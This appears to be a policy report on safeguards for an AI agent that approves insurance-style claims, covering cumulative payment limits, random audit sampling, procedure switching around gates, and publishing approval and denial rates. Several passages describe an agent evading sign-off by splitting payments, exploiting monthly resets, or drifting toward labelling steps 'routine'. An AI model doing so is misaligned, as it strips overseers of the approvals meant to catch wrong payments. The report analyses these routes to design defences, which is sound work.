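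The fund could require sign-off when the total paid to one claimant within 90 days would exceed $1,000. The second $900 payment would then go to a reviewer, along with the total so far. A legitimate benefit of $300 a week would also exceed the limit in its fourth week. To avoid repeated requests, a reviewer could approve the whole expected amount at the start, such as $3,600 over twelve weeks, and further sign-off would be needed only if the payments exceeded that amount.

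The software should keep the total, not the agent, and the fund has to decide which payments to add together. Adding them up by claimant would miss a clinic that receives small payments for many patients, so the fund may need a second total for each bank account. The period should also move forward each day, because if it restarted on the first of each month, the agent could pay nearly twice the limit within two days.

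Colombia's cap on additions suggests that a cumulative limit can become a new target. Of the contracts clustered below the tender limit, 16.2% grew by the full 50% that the law allows, compared with 10.9% of those just above. The cap probably did stop some of them from growing further. Cumulative limits for AI agents are still largely a proposal. A money total also cannot detect harm that comes from combining different steps, as when the agent in Hossain and colleagues' study copied invoice details and then asked to send them to an auditor.

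### Random checks on the free side

The fund can also have a person check a random sample of the steps that need no sign-off. If it checks each step with probability r, independently of the others, the chance of checking at least one of n steps is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

At a 2% checking rate, the chance of checking at least one of 50 payments is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The last column of the table assumes that reviewers recognise the problem in half of the faulty steps they check.

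| Number of steps | At least one check at 2% | At least one check at 5% | Problem found at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 18% | 40% | 10% |
| 50 | 64% | 92% | 39% |
| 150 | 95% | Over 99.9% | 78% |

Splitting a payment into more parts makes it more likely that at least one part will be randomly checked, which partly offsets the advantage of keeping each part under the limit. Random checks are unlikely to catch a single harmful payment, so the fund still needs a fixed limit for large payments.

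The checks also often come late. If the fund held every payment it selected and stopped the series at the first one, about 31 of the 50 payments would still go out on average, or $28,000 of the $45,000. A reviewer who checks a payment should also see the others to the same claimant, because $900 for physiotherapy on its own gives them no reason to object.

In the hypothetical month of claims, the agent approves 17,500, so checking 2% of them would add 350 reviews. A reviewer who can carefully read 800 files a month would spend nearly half their time on these. About eight of the 350 would be invalid. Catching eight would not stop much fraud directly, but several months of checks would show whether wrong approvals were becoming more common.

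ACC's weekly checks on accepted claims, which covered about 3% of them in the first year, show that an organisation can run such checks at scale. They are good evidence that sampling can measure errors, but not that it deters anyone from seeking a wrong approval, because ACC had no comparison group without checks. Whoever prepares the cases, including the agent, must also be unable to predict which ones will be checked.

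### Choosing the route with no gate

People can also avoid a requirement by using a different procedure. Colombia bans most direct contracting, in which a buyer chooses a supplier without competition, for about four months before a presidential election. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño compared four election years with ten other years. Direct contracting fell by 95% during the ban, but the number of contracts in the two weeks before it was about three times as high as in other years. Small purchases, which remained legal, rose by 18% during the ban.

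Chile saw the same response when a rule was loosened. After a reform raised the ceiling for simplified direct purchases in December 2024, the monthly number of formal tenders in the affected range fell from 4,775 to 837. The law allowed this, so it was not an abuse. But an organisation that adds a gate to one route should expect cases to move to other routes, and should count them there.

Applicants can do something similar if they know what software will approve. A visa applicant might state a particular purpose of travel or length of stay because it matches the rule for routine cases. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada tries to prevent this by keeping its triage rules secret. Its *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* says that secrecy helps prevent fraud and protects the immigration programmes and public safety.

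As a second safeguard, the officer who makes the final decision on a visitor's application can overturn the software's finding that the applicant is eligible, so someone who dishonestly meets the rule may still fail. The department also compares the software's results with applications that receive a full human review. It publishes no figures on how much fraud the secrecy prevents.

Secrecy makes the system harder to hold to account. If the software sends an applicant to an officer, the applicant can't find out which rule was responsible or whether it misread a document. Outsiders can't test whether a rule puts people from certain countries or occupations in the slow queue. The department says lawyers, policy experts, migration officers and data analysts review the rules, but it doesn't mention an independent auditor. It also says the rules follow a simple if-then logic that reviewers can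 easily understand, so it could explain them.

Secrecy may also hurt honest applicants more than determined cheats, because a consultant who files hundreds of applications can learn from the outcomes, while a family that applies once can't. The department could publish how often the software approves applicants of each nationality, and let an outside auditor inspect the exact rules in confidence. It could also tell everyone which documents a complete application needs, since sending the right bank statement isn't gaming the system. None of these steps would remove the conflict entirely, because detailed statistics could reveal parts of a rule.

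### When the agent supplies the label

Whether an AI agent's action needs sign-off often depends on a label such as "routine" or "reversible". If the agent or the supplier of a tool chooses the label, then over time more actions can be given labels that exempt them from approval, even if nobody intends that.

Suppose 20 of every 100 steps the claims agent takes are borderline. One version of the agent labels 8 of them routine and another labels 12. If each request for sign-off takes half an hour, the second version finishes the 100 steps two hours sooner. A manager who chooses versions by speed will pick the second, and next time will pick one that labels even more borderline steps routine. Training can have the same effect if it rewards finished tasks and counts waiting as a failure. Suppliers face a similar pressure, because customers may prefer a tool that interrupts them less.

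The fund can reduce the drift by preventing anyone who gains from a lenient label from choosing it, as *L3M* does with tool makers. It could also check labels by taking a sample of steps that the agent called reversible and trying to reverse them on a copy of the system. When it compares versions of the agent, it should leave out any time saved by asking less often. It should also track the share of steps labelled routine, since a rise from 60% to 75% with no change in the work would need an explanation. These measures are based on how the drift arises and still need testing on working agents.

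### Publishing both rates

Like Washington, some other American states require insurers to report their decisions. RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) describes a Maryland law under which insurers report adverse decisions every quarter and the state can investigate a significant increase. From January 2027, Utah will require insurers to publish statistics on both approvals and denials.

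Publishing both the approval rate and the denial rate is better, because an insurer can lower its denial rate by relabeling denials without changing its approval rate. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests, approves 900, denies 60 and leaves 40 waiting for more paperwork. If it moves 30 of the denials into the waiting group, its denial rate falls from 6% to 3%, but its approval rate stays at 90% and no additional patients receive treatment. Relabeling could also inflate the approval rate, so the insurer should count an approval only if it granted the whole request on time, and report reduced awards separately.

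Published rates can mislead when the mix of cases changes. An insurer could also raise its approval rate by approving treatments that patients don't need, though this matters less for a company that earns money from refusals, like those in Medicare's pilot, than for one that wants to please doctors. The state laws are too recent to show whether publication changes how insurers behave, but separate categories can at least make a change visible. If ACC had recorded its deadline declines under a general heading, its figures would not have shown them rising eightfold between 2017 and 2025.
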